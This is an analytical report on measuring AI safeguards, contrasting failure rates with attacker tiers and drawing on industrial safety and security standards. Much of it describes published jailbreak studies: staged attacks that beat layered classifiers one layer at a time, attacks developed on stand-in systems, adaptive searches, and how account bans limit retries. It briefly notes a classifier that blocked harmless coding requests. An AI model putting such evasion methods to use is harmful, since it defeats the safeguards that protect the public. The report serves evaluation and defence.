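Anthropic published a draft scale for rating such findings after Fable 5 returned. It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

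| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Gives expert-level output or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many tasks, targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or only a trusted reporter knows it | Already public |

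If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise the scorer adds up the four scores and looks up a provisional level. The scorer may raise that level if it seems to understate the danger, but may never lower it. For example, the scorer might raise it if a jailbreak has revealed a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. The scorer might also raise it if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem.

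The rating needs this discretion partly because adding the scores can produce odd results. A secret jailbreak that helps experts break into one vital system, but only after weeks of skilled prompting, would score high for capability gain and low on everything else. A well-known, easy and broad jailbreak that helps people only slightly could get a higher total. The scorer can raise the first jailbreak's rating but can't lower the second's, so the scale errs on the side of caution. Braband's objection to multiplying ranked categories applies to adding them too, since nobody has shown that a point for discoverability is worth as much as a point for capability gain.

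Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. It imagines a jailbroken model finding the flaw that month, assumes no other tool could have found it then, and rates the jailbreak as severe. If a jailbroken model does the same thing today, the rating is CJS-0, because every scanner can now detect the flaw. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the same difficulty for capability thresholds, since an ability that is advanced today may become routine defensive practice later.

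By this logic, the Amazon bypass would presumably be CJS-0 if Anthropic's description is accurate, and close to the top of the scale if the one officials gave Fox Business is. The scale wouldn't have settled the dispute by itself, but it would have directed both sides to test whether weaker models could do everything the bypass unlocked. Anthropic tries to apply a similar test when deciding what Fable 5 should block. It aims to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and regards finding the rest as low-risk.

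A CJS level rates a jailbreak that someone has already found, so it can't show how secure a system is. An untested model has no CJS ratings, while a thoroughly tested one may have dozens. To turn the ratings into a requirement, a regulator would also have to specify the search, for example by requiring that a named team working for a month find nothing above CJS-1.

The CJS scale is meant to reflect real-world harm, but it also depends partly on who could cause that harm. Ease of weaponisation and discoverability both measure how much effort an attacker needs, and Anthropic separates skill at using language models from skill at hacking, which belongs under capability gain. The Common Criteria also score the effort an attack takes, but there more effort counts in the product's favour, while on the CJS scale it makes the jailbreak less severe.

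### Who should do the scoring

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, wants the government to rate jailbreaks. Its paper *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published while Fable 5 was still offline, proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and rate it on four axes. Three measure much the same things as Anthropic's scale: how many requests the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people could obtain the method. The fourth, depth, has no direct equivalent there. It distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one question from one that lasts through a conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. Depth seems worth including because a whole cyberattack takes many steps.

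CNAS would then match the response to the rating. A developer might patch a minor jailbreak, limit access to users with verified identities after a more serious one, and withdraw the model only in the worst cases. The government could also help secure the systems that attackers are likely to target. This last measure is the closest parallel to Marszal's relay, because a jailbreak does less harm if the systems it helps attack are better protected.

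Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale but object to developers grading jailbreaks of their own models. A company that boasts of withstanding outside testers has a reason to rate their findings low, and most companies don't publish their criteria. They want every developer to publish a rubric and, ideally, to let an independent expert hear appeals. In the longer term, they want an outside organisation to receive the reports, grade them consistently and notify every company affected. In the Fable 5 case, the main evidence about severity was that weaker models could do the same tasks, and it came from Anthropic's own tests.

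They also call for similar scales in other fields where misuse could be catastrophic, which would include biology. The Log4Shell rule would be risky there. Defenders can find and fix a software flaw that every scanner detects, but they have no such fix for the people a pathogen infects if several models will explain how to make it more dangerous. A biology scale with the same rule would rate each new jailbreak as less severe while the danger to the public stayed the same or grew.

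## The case for using both scales

The emergency shut-off in a chemical plant has to work both when a part wears out and when someone breaks into the plant's network. Engineers can give it a safety integrity level for the first problem and a security level for the second. The argument for rating AI safeguards on both scales is that the scales measure different things, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the other.

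### How industry joins the two standards

In May 2019 the IEC published *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (IEC TR 63069, 2019), a guide to using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. It is a technical report, so it contains recommendations but no binding requirements. Hunter (2019), a member of the working group that wrote it, explains its three guiding principles in *Safety and effective or not cybersecurity countermeasures*. Security measures should protect safety functions from attack, safety functions should not open a way around the security measures, and neither should stop the other from working. Hunter's examples come from railway interlocking, the equipment that keeps trains off conflicting routes. An intruder could use a password meant for emergencies, or an update could cause the security software to misclassify the interlocking's normal activity as an attack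 and block it.

Under the first principle, engineers should evaluate a safety function on "the assumption of effective (security) countermeasures". The gas vessel's limit of one failure in 400 demands then holds only if nobody has tampered with the valve. Hunter defends the assumption by arguing that engineers can't assure security as firmly as a SIL, because they don't know every vulnerability in a system or how skilled its attackers will be. Without the assumption, they would have to count security as certain to fail, as they would any other part whose reliability they can't establish.

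Peter Sieber of HIMA, a maker of safety systems, describes a stricter reading in Chemical Processing's *Address Safety And Security In Tandem* (2019). Under this reading, the remaining security risk must not push dangerous failures above the rate that the SIL allows, which he puts at one in 1,000 years for SIL 3. This would give the plant's neighbours a better assurance, but meeting the requirement takes an estimate of how often attacks will succeed, which a security level doesn't provide.

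Ladkin (2019), in *IEC 63069, and Cybersecurity in IEC 61508*, does not object to asking for effective security, but thinks it wrong to assume it when evaluating safety. TR 63069 relies on a "security environment" in which all the relevant countermeasures are in place and effective. Ladkin (2019) points out in *IEC TR 63069* that the technical report never suggests checking whether the security analysis was complete. He prefers a definition from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, that lists the threats and attackers considered, so that a safety engineer can see which ones are missing. An attacker tier would be a short version of that list. The claim for the valve would then be one failure in 400 demands, provided that no attacker is stronger than SL 2.

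In April 2025, DIN began a project called *Framework for safety and security* to prepare a successor to the 2019 guide. The new document is meant to contain requirements as well as recommendations.

### Letting weak security lower a safety rating

*Systems engineering approach to functional safety and cyber security* (Kosmowski, 2020) proposes a way to enforce the condition. An engineer calculates the SIL as usual, works out a single security level for the equipment, and takes the lower of the two numbers as the final SIL.

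His example is a safety system with three sensors, one controller and two actuators, such as valves. Its calculated probability of failure on demand is about 1 in 7,350, which is SIL 3. The system's security levels on the seven foundational requirements are (3, 2, 3, 2, 2, 3, 2). They average 2.43, which rounds to 2, so the final rating falls to SIL 2. Raising the second and fourth levels to 3 brings the average to 2.71 and restores SIL 3. *Integrated Functional Safety and Cybersecurity Analysis Method for Smart Manufacturing Systems* (Kosmowski, Śliwiński and Piesik, 2019) applies a similar rule to a door lock on a tyre cord production line. Weak security lowers the lock's rating by one grade, but the lock still meets its requirement.

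The rule is useful because excellent hardware can't make up for poor security, but its arithmetic is harder to defend. Raising any one of the four 2s to a 3 would have restored SIL 3, even the 2 for data confidentiality, which may do nothing to stop an intruder from disabling the valves. Kosmowski lets experts give such a requirement less weight, but the result is still an average, and an intruder needs only one weak point to break in. The drop to SIL 2 also implies a failure rate between one in 1,000 and one in 100, but nobody has estimated that rate, and an intruder who controls the system can make it fail every time.

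Braband, by contrast, aims to keep safety and security requirements for railways, and their certification, separate. That seems the better model for AI. A product would have to pass on both scales, and nobody would convert one result into the other.

### The Triton attack

In 2017 attackers took over a Tricon, a highly rated safety controller that shuts a plant down when conditions become dangerous. Schneider Electric's *Tricon* page advertises certification up to safety integrity level (SIL) 3 and more than a billion hours of operation with no failure on demand. When TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, certified version 10.2.1, it tested the controller against the functional safety standard IEC 61508 and standards for fire protection and electrical equipment.

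The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes an attack on a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The attackers moved from the plant's office network to its control network and then to its safety system, where they installed malicious software, known as Triton, on the controllers and gained complete remote control. If the plant had then entered an unsafe state, they could have caused serious damage and deaths. The US government attributes the software to a Russian state research institute, and prosecutors have charged one of its programmers, as Fortune (2022) reported. According to Fox Business' *Hack at Saudi Petrochemical Plant Compromised a Safety Shut-Off System*, investigators dated the earliest code to June 2016, more than a year before the plant's owner noticed anything.

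The owner noticed because a bug in the attackers' software produced an anomaly. Several controllers detected it, and the plant shut down safely. The controllers handled the bug as they should handle any fault. Schneider's record of a billion hours may well be accurate, but the SIL 3 rating never covered resistance to intruders.

Setting a target security level would at least have led the plant's operators to ask which attackers it had to withstand. In Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*, Andrew Kling of Schneider blamed the plant because its safety system was reachable from the company's wider network and staff had left a physical key on the controller in the position that allows reprogramming. Kling has an interest in blaming the customer, and the attackers had also used a previously unknown flaw in his company's product. But an SL 3 target would have ruled out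 part of what he describes. According to Kosmowski and colleagues' summary of the standard, that level requires control networks to be independent of other networks. It is much less certain that an SL 3 plant would have stopped this group.

Schneider released a corrected version in June 2018. Fierce Sensors' *Controller Enables Safety For High-Hazard Industries* describes it as the first safety system of its kind with certificates for both safety and cybersecurity. It is certified to SIL 3 for safety but only to Level 1 for cybersecurity, which is well short of a claim that it can stop a state. After the shutdown, the attackers had broken into one of the plant's file servers to find out how its staff had responded.

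### Sorting AI failures by cause

No published source has applied the principles of TR 63069 to AI safeguards, or set both a failure rate and an attacker tier for the same AI product. MLCommons comes close by grading ordinary and adversarial prompts separately, but both grades are failure rates. Dividing AI failures between the two scales therefore means extrapolating from industrial practice.

*The Notion of Security Risk* makes the chance of harm from an attack depend on who knows about the flaw, which suggests a test for choosing between the scales. A failure should be graded by attacker capability if it would become more common once its cause was public. A failure rate is enough when publicity would not change how often the failure happens.

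Failures that nobody is trying to cause, such as harmful answers to people who aren't looking for them and wrongful refusals, are best measured by how often they occur. For deliberate attempts to extract dangerous help, it is better to grade safeguards by how capable an attacker they can withstand.

Classifier outages are accidents too, and a developer can count them in hours per month, but only if the model stops answering risky questions while the classifier is down. If it keeps answering them, an attacker can wait for an outage or try to cause one. But stopping can also cause harm. A biology assistant can usually stop answering for an hour without hurting anyone, but a chatbot that people consult in medical emergencies may not be able to. The Tricon certificate makes a similar distinction between emergency shut-off systems, which are safe with the power off, and fire and gas systems, some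 of which need power to act.

Some users are harder to place. Someone in distress might ask a general chatbot about ways to hurt themselves, get a refusal and a helpline number, and reword the question a dozen times. An adaptive attacker also rewords requests after each refusal, but this person isn't studying the safeguard, and people in distress will ask such questions whether or not it has a known weakness. TR 63069 treats "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as a matter of safety and malevolent action as a matter of security. The distressed user should therefore be counted under the rate, and the seriousness of the harm is a reason to set a strict one.

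Testers should measure the failure rate per conversation rather than per request. If a model complies with one harmful request in 1,000, and the failures are independent, a person who asks twelve times has a 1.2 per cent chance of getting a harmful answer. The chance is higher if the model becomes more likely to comply as a conversation goes on, so the test has to include long conversations.

The reverse case is a curious teenager who pastes in a jailbreak from social media. The teenager has no harmful purpose and no skill, but the failure becomes common once somebody posts the method, and the same text would work for someone who meant harm. The failure therefore belongs on the attacker scale, at the tier for published jailbreaks.

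The teenager's conversation will also turn up in any sample of ordinary traffic. A developer that could exclude it as "really a jailbreak" could exclude other embarrassing failures with the same excuse. It would be safer to count every harmful answer in the sample, whatever its cause, and to test against attackers separately. Some failures would then count twice, which is harmless as long as nobody adds the two results.

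### A specification for the biology assistant

The company with the hypothetical biology assistant could write its requirements in two parts, with rates for accidents and an attacker tier for misuse. All the numbers are invented.

| Failure | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers in ordinary use | At most 1 in 100 requests that the assistant should decline | 300 such requests from ordinary users, with no harmful answer |
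| Wrongful refusals | At most 1 in 200 harmless requests | A random sample of traffic, judged by biologists |
| Classifier outages | No answers to biology questions during an outage, and at most one hour of outage a month | Operating records |
| Deliberate misuse | Level 3 for questions about weaponising a pathogen | A hired team with specialist skills and several months finds no universal jailbreak |

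The first row counts only requests that the assistant should decline, because a company could meet a limit based on all requests without any safeguards. Suppose the assistant receives a million requests a month, and 100 of them, from students and researchers who mean no harm, stray into material it should withhold. A limit of one harmful answer per 10,000 requests of any kind would allow it to answer all 100. Counting an emergency shut-off's failures per demand avoids the same problem.

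At 100 a month, collecting 300 of these requests takes three months. The company also has to find them among three million others. If it searches with its own classifier, the sample will leave out requests the classifier misses, and the measured rate will be too low. To avoid this, it would need human reviewers or an independent classifier to search part of the traffic.

The rates also depend on the last row, just as the valve's failure rate depends on nobody tampering with it. Once a working jailbreak is public, the traffic changes, and a rate measured the month before no longer describes the assistant. The company should therefore publish the attacker tier and the test date with the rates.

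Companies and regulators would still have to choose a tolerable rate of harmful answers and an attacker tier for each danger. No published source derives that rate from a tolerable amount of harm for a real AI product, or establishes which tier a given danger calls for.

### How one requirement strains another

Suppose the assistant meets all its rates and wrongly refuses 3,000 harmless requests a month, below its ceiling of about 5,000. In the third week of testing, the hired team finds a universal jailbreak. The company lowers the classifier's blocking threshold until it catches the disguised requests, and wrongful refusals rise to 20,000 a month. The assistant now resists the team but exceeds its ceiling. The university laboratories would receive most of the extra refusals. Anthropic accepted a similar trade-off with its new classifier for Fable 5, which blocked more harmless coding requests.

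The ceiling prevents the company from meeting the attacker tier by refusing nearly everything, so it has to find a better classifier or a different kind of safeguard. If the company relaxes the classifier for verified laboratories, a stolen laboratory account becomes a way around the safeguard, much like the emergency password in Hunter's interlocking.

Frequent updates cause a different problem. Sieber notes that every change to a safety system requires a review and new checks, usually with the system out of operation, so a plant that installs security patches every month can't also run for a year without interruption. The AI company may want to update its classifier every week as new jailbreaks appear, but it needs three months to collect the evidence for its first requirement. It can run the 300 stored requests on each new version within hours. But if its engineers have used those requests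 to tune the classifier, a clean result is much weaker evidence of how it will handle the next 300.

Somebody has to settle these conflicts. Squair's *IEC TR 63069* (2019) quotes Ladkin's example of an airport terminal that should stay open day and night because of its vending machines but, for security, should open only when guards are on duty. If separate teams write the two requirements, neither team is responsible for comparing them. Control Global's *The clash of safety and security* (2024) advises every organisation to decide in advance whether safety or security takes priority in an unforeseen conflict, because an operator can't call a meeting in the middle of the night. It favours putting safety first and relying on the separation between network zones to contain the intruder. An AI company could make the same kind of decision for each type of request. When in doubt, the biology assistant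 might refuse requests about weaponising a pathogen but answer those about routine laboratory work.

### Reporting the flattering number

One objection is that a company with two scales will advertise whichever makes it look better. Tricon's billion hours were a true and impressive figure that had no bearing on the attack. A company can also treat a rating on one scale as if it were a rating on the other. Ladkin (2019) describes an example in another message in the *IEC TR 63069* discussion. A developer wants to use security software rated SL 3 in a SIL 3 safety function but lacks the paperwork that IEC 61508 requires, so it declares that SL 3 corresponds to SIL 3 and, if it is "really slick", tries to get that into a standard. Ladkin had dealt with such attempts at least four times in a few years. An AI company could similarly present a low failure rate on plain questions as proof that its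 model resists jailbreaks.

But a single scale allows selective reporting too. When xAI had only its 1-in-20 limit, no second requirement obliged it to report how its models did against jailbreaks. With two requirements, readers can at least see when a result is missing. A buyer or regulator could insist that the company set both requirements in advance, publish both results together and treat failing either one as failing overall. This would keep the useful part of Kosmowski's rule without the averaging.

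This reply works only if someone outside the company can impose the requirements. If the company sets its own, it can still choose a tier it knows it will pass, or define "harmful" narrowly enough to meet any required rate.

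## Does a failure rate mean anything against an attacker who adapts?

The specification for the biology assistant sets failure rates for accidents and an attacker tier for deliberate misuse. A supporter of failure rates could argue that the tier is unnecessary. If a safeguard fails only once in 1,000 attempts, and the company keeps lowering that rate, an attacker should eventually get past it as rarely as anyone else. Whether this is right depends mostly on what happens when the attacker keeps trying.

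### Three thousand tries

Suppose each try gets past the safeguard with probability 0.001, and no try affects any other. The chance that n tries all fail is 0.999^n, so the attacker's chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999^n

If a safeguard fails once in 1,000 tries and each try is independent, an attacker has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one success after 100 tries, 63 per cent after 1,000 and 95 per cent after 3,000. By the same formula, a tester needs 3,000 prompts without a failure to support a claim of "less than 1 in 1,000". Roughly speaking, anyone who can send enough prompts to check the claim can also defeat the safeguard. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the attacker needs about 300,000 tries for the same 95 per cent chance, which is too many to type by hand, but a program could send them.

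An attacker who can reuse a jailbreak needs far fewer tries. Suppose the attacker needs answers to 50 questions. If every answer took a fresh search, all 50 would take 50,000 tries on average. But if the first success is a jailbreak that works on 90 per cent of further questions, the other 49 answers take about 54 more tries. If the attacker then posts the jailbreak, the next person can get all 50 answers in about 56 tries. For anyone who has the method, the safeguard fails 90 per cent of the time, even if its average failure rate over the tester's prompts is still 0.1 per cent.

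A model can have a low average failure rate and still be vulnerable to reusable jailbreaks, and this may be true of Grok 4.5. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports that the model complied with only 0.73 per cent of the prompts it should have refused when testers used a broad set of jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports 63 jailbreaks for the same model that each worked on more than 75 per cent of requests in at least one dangerous domain. The two tests used different requests and different attacks, so both results can be accurate.

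### What bans change

The failure-rate side has a good reply, which is that real attackers don't get unlimited free tries, because developers close suspicious accounts. Suppose each failed try carries a 10 per cent chance of a ban. On any one try, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.001, gets banned with probability 0.999 × 0.1 = 0.0999, and otherwise can try again. Every account therefore ends in either a success or a ban, and the chance that it ends in a success is

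0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.0999) ≈ 0.0099

or about 1 per cent. The 3,000 tries that made success nearly certain are out of reach, because an account lasts only about ten tries on average.

An attacker with 100 accounts lasting ten tries each gets about 1,000 tries, and so is back to the 63 per cent chance that 1,000 tries give without bans. How much harder the ban makes the attack depends on what a new account requires. Setting up 100 accounts is a nuisance if each needs only an email address, but most people could never get that many if each needs a verified identity.

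When accounts are scarce, the failure rate matters a great deal:

| Failure rate per try | Chance of success with 1 account | With 5 accounts | With 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 38% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 5% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% |

This seems to be the strongest point in favour of rates. If something else limits the number of tries, a low rate limits the attacker's chance of success, which can't exceed the number of tries multiplied by the chance per try. But "five accounts" or "100 accounts" describes the attacker's resources, so the reply still relies on part of the attacker tier. The chance per try also has to be the attacker's own, which may be very different from a rate measured on other people's prompts.

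The 10 per cent is invented, and public figures for real ban rates are hard to find. A rule that strict would also lock out about ten innocent students and researchers a month if applied to the 100 innocent requests that the biology assistant should decline each month.

### Odds that are not constant

Both calculations assume that every try has the same odds and that the tries are independent. Neither assumption is exactly true, and the ways they fail don't all favour the attacker.

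An average failure rate of 1 in 1,000 could mean that every request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting an answer. It could also mean that the model always answers certain requests, which make up 1 in 1,000, and always refuses the rest. In the second case, someone who repeats a refused request 3,000 times never gets an answer.

Real models seem to be somewhere in between. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, using another AI model as the attacker. In the strongest method, the attacking model revised its prompts in up to three steps, based on the target's replies. Just over half of the successes against Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came at the first step, and each later step added fewer than the one before. Some requests got through quickly, while most of the others did not get through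 at all. Putting the first step's success rate into the formula above would therefore overestimate what further steps achieve.

The repeated-try model sometimes fits fairly well. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on classifiers that read a model's internal activity, reports one experiment in which the attacker gained from repeated attempts, but several rounds of adaptation did no better than repeating the first round.

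A more careful version of the failure-rate approach drops the assumption of constant odds. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each prompt its own probability of producing a harmful answer, which they estimate by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful text. If the probabilities for n prompts are p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

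1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

A few prompts with unusually high probabilities often account for most of this risk, and a small test may miss all of them. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts. They found that it tends to grow in a regular way with the size of the set. For example, the worst of 100 prompts might work 1 time in 10⁴ and the worst of 1,000 might work 1 time in 10³, so the exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase in prompts, it falls to 2.25 for 10,000 prompts and about 1.7 for 100,000. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then work about 1 time in 180, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 time in 50.

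They tested the method on prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the result for the worst of 90,000, and 86 per cent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method underestimated the danger about a third of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the prompts instead of only the worst ones.

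This forecast is much better than an average, and a factor of ten is respectable for events this rare. But it assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, and Jones and colleagues limit their misuse forecasts to adversaries who don't adapt. An attacker who learns from each refusal is drawing prompts from a different source by the tenth try. Several groups have measured how much that matters.

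### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes the draft MLCommons jailbreak benchmark. Each of 39 open-weight text models first answers 1,200 prompts covering twelve kinds of hazard. An attack generator then rewrites every prompt using publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model answers again. The same automated evaluator judges both sets of answers.

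On the unmodified prompts, 79.89 per cent of the answers were acceptable. Under attack, the figure dropped to 60.07 per cent, so the failure rate roughly doubled, from 20 to 40 per cent. MLCommons calls this drop the "Resilience Gap". Thirty-five of the 39 models got a lower grade under attack, and six of those fell by two grades. Three models earned Very Good on the unmodified prompts, but none did better than Good under attack.

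The size of the gap is less certain than these figures suggest. When Goel and colleagues checked the evaluator against 921 answers of known quality, it passed 17.1 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 29.7 per cent of the acceptable ones. If the same errors occurred throughout the attacked half of the benchmark, a true failure rate of 19 per cent would produce the measured 40 per cent. Goel and colleagues accept these error rates for a draft but not for a full release. MLCommons had planned that release for early 2026 (*Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*) but still lists the benchmark as a draft.

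The average also hides large differences between techniques. All but one of the techniques cut at least one model's score by more than 30 points, while the weakest had almost no effect overall. The benchmark weights all techniques equally, so adding a useless one would make every model look more resistant. Goel and colleagues don't present their grades as a risk assessment, because "the attacker only needs to succeed once".

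### A layered defence that scored zero

The benchmark's attacks are fixed in advance, so its results concern an attacker who has read about jailbreaks but doesn't adapt. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested directly what difference adapting makes. The team, from the research organisation FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, built a layered defence around an open model, with one classifier checking requests and another checking answers. They then tried to break it with requests that have no innocent use, and counted an attack as successful only if an automated grader gave the answer the maximum score for harmfulness.

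The strongest standard attack tried up to 40 rewordings of each request and never got a harmful answer. An attack designed for layered defences, using the same 40 rewordings, succeeded on 71 per cent of requests.

The team gave the defender an advantage by setting the classifiers so strictly that the system turned away 15 per cent of harmless requests, more than most companies would accept. The attacker also had an advantage, being able to see which layer had blocked each request. McKenzie and colleagues note that users of Claude Opus 4 could see this too at the time, and that users of GPT-5 could work it out. Developing the attack took 507 hours of computing on high-end AI chips. At an assumed $3 an hour, that would cost about $1,500, which a determined individual could afford.

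The result also affects whether failure rates can be multiplied across layers. In the earlier example, independent failure rates of 1 in 20 for the model and 1 in 50 for the classifier combined to 1 in 1,000, so an attacker who has to beat both at once would need about 1,000 tries on average. An attacker who can work on each layer separately needs about 20 tries for the model and 50 for the classifier, so the tries add up to 70 instead of multiplying. The total of 70 assumes that the two solutions still work when combined, which was only partly true in the experiment. The staged attack did somewhat worse against the bare model than the standard attack did, so the layers still gave some protection. McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike, so that an attacker can't tell which layer is responsible.

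They also tried the attack without practising on the target. They developed it against a simpler stand-in system, and it then succeeded on 33 per cent of requests to the real one. This took only 15 hours of computing.

That version weakens the argument from bans, because most of the search takes place unmonitored on the attacker's own computers, and only the 40 rewordings of each request reach the target. At the assumed 10 per cent risk, 40 failed tries would use up about four accounts, compared with about 100 for 1,000 tries. McKenzie and colleagues point out that monitoring is less likely to catch this kind of attack. However, they could not transfer every part of it, and they expect it to fail against a classifier that checks the answer while the model is still writing it, as many commercial systems do.

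### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose the attack it thought most likely to work against each defence and adapted it to that defence. Most of the 12 failed more than 90 per cent of the time. One had reported a 2 per cent attack success rate on a fixed benchmark but failed 96 per cent of the time against the adapted attack. Four of the defences were filters, and the most resistant of these failed 71 per cent of the time.

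The team also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants, who broke every defence they faced. On a selected subset of the tasks, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time.

These striking numbers are weaker evidence about jailbreaks than they may seem. Most of the defences guard mainly against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a document or web page to hijack another person's AI system. Only two were built mainly to stop jailbreaks, and those failed 98 and 100 per cent of the time. The automated attacks on the filters also received the filter's confidence score after each try, which an outsider would rarely see.

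Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken at all, not how hard that would be. A result of 96 per cent therefore shows that a well-resourced expert gets through, though an amateur might not. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having because they block some unsophisticated attacks. A supporter of attacker tiers could conclude from the study that the 12 defences may hold at the lowest tier and fail at a higher one.

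Franco compared fixed and adaptive attacks on recent commercial models. Six fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play templates, produced harmful answers in 0.17 per cent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04 per cent on Fable 5. Adaptive search succeeded on 8.5 and 5.0 per cent of requests, respectively. This comparison slightly favours adaptive search, which tries many prompts per request, while each disguise gets one try. Together, the six disguises succeeded on at most 1 per cent of requests on Opus 4.8 and about 0.2 per cent on Fable 5. Adaptive search still succeeded at least eight times as often on Opus 4.8 and more than 20 times as often on Fable 5.

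So fixed tests have understated the danger from adaptive attackers by a factor of eight in one case and by far more in others. Because the factor varies so much, a regulator cannot correct for it by multiplying every score by the same number. Nobody can convert a score of "0 per cent" or "0.2 per cent" on a fixed test into the chance that a safeguard will withstand an expert.

### Rates measured against attackers

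The problem with these studies is mostly who made the attempts, and a failure rate can also be measured against people who adapt. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), a project to train models to follow the right instructions when several conflict, 127 paid testers attacked versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and refined their attempts as they went. They succeeded on 36.2 per cent of tasks against the original model. Their success rate fell to 11.7 per cent after the training, and to 7.1 per cent when a monitor also checked the model's output, even though they made more attempts per task against the improved versions.

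A drop from 36 to 7 per cent against people who were trying hard is useful, and it is evidence against the view that adaptive attackers defeat every safeguard equally. But the 7.1 per cent depends on those 127 people, the time they had and the bounties they could win. A company would have to describe the attackers alongside the figure to publish it honestly. The result would be close to a security level, but with a success rate instead of a pass or fail.

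### What a fixed test is still good for

A fixed test can show that a new version of a model is worse than the old one. Franco used two methods of attack on the same 7,826 requests and got harmful answers from Fable 5 on 2.7 per cent of attempts and from its successor, Fable 5.1, on 8.2 per cent. Most of the increase came from one-off persuasive rewordings, which use no feedback from the target. Their success rate rose from 0.4 to 7.6 per cent. A developer could run a test like this before every release.

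Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5, and so stands by the direction of the change but not its size. Fable 5 also left far more prompts unanswered, which improves a model's score without making its answers safer. Fable 5.1 did better in one important category, requests that endanger children, where adaptive search succeeded about half as often as it did against Fable 5. A single overall rate would have hidden that improvement, so a developer looking for regressions should keep the categories separate.

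Rates also remain the right measure for ordinary use, where nobody is searching for a weakness. A fixed test can also set a minimum standard. If a model answers one in five plainly worded harmful requests, as the average model in the MLCommons test appeared to do, its resistance to experts hardly matters, because people can misuse it without any expertise. The evaluator probably misjudged some of those answers, but a model that really fails this often can be rejected in an afternoon, without hiring anyone to attack it. Passing such a test is a reason to move on to harder ones.

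### What would vindicate rates

The case for using failure rates would be much stronger if scores on fixed tests reliably predicted how well models hold up against new attacks by experts. The scores would only need to rank models in the right order and show roughly how far apart they are, even if they didn't match the experts' success rates.

Some evidence supports this. For the two weaker models in their study, Timm and colleagues found that random combinations of known techniques and combinations guided by experts tended to succeed most on the same pairings of model and domain, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten pairings. However, both searches drew on the same set of techniques, and neither included attacks that adapt to the target. Franco's results also support it, since Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 on both the fixed disguises and the adaptive search, but with only two models, the two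 rankings would agree half the time by chance.

The published defences are the main evidence against it. Most had failure rates near zero before Nasr and colleagues attacked them, so those rates couldn't distinguish the filter that then failed 71 per cent of the time from the defences that failed almost always. Nasr and colleagues also say that defences reporting near-zero rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break. The best commercial models will presumably also have rates near zero on any fixed test that developers have had time to study, and buyers and regulators most need predictions about those models.

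A convincing study would need a few dozen models, including many that score close to zero. Testers would record each model's score on a fixed test and publish a forecast of how well it would withstand expert attack. Experts who hadn't seen the test would then attack every model for the same number of hours, using any method they liked. If the forecasts were accurate, and stayed accurate after developers knew what the test contained, a company could use the test in place of most of the expensive expert work. A regulator could also find the score that usually goes with surviving a month of attack by a skilled team and make that score the limit.

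## Can resistance to an attacker be measured, and how long does the result hold?

Requiring a safeguard to survive a month of attack by a skilled team is fair only if another equally skilled team would get a similar result. The result also has to hold for as long as buyers and regulators rely on it. Testers have measured resistance in expert hours, dollars and computing power. Each unit can put safeguards in a rough order, but the same number can mean quite different things in different tests.

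### Hours of expert work

Ratings for safes use minutes, so hours are an obvious unit for AI safeguards. Davies used them throughout his December 2025 talk. His team needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak some developers' latest models and about five hours for others'.

A single timing is very imprecise, though. If a team has the same chance of success in every hour it works and succeeds once after seven hours, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true average is 2 to about 280 hours. If ten equally skilled teams averaged seven hours, the interval would narrow to between 4 and 15 hours. Real testers learn as they go, so their chances aren't constant, but one run still can't show whether a safeguard usually holds for a day or a month.

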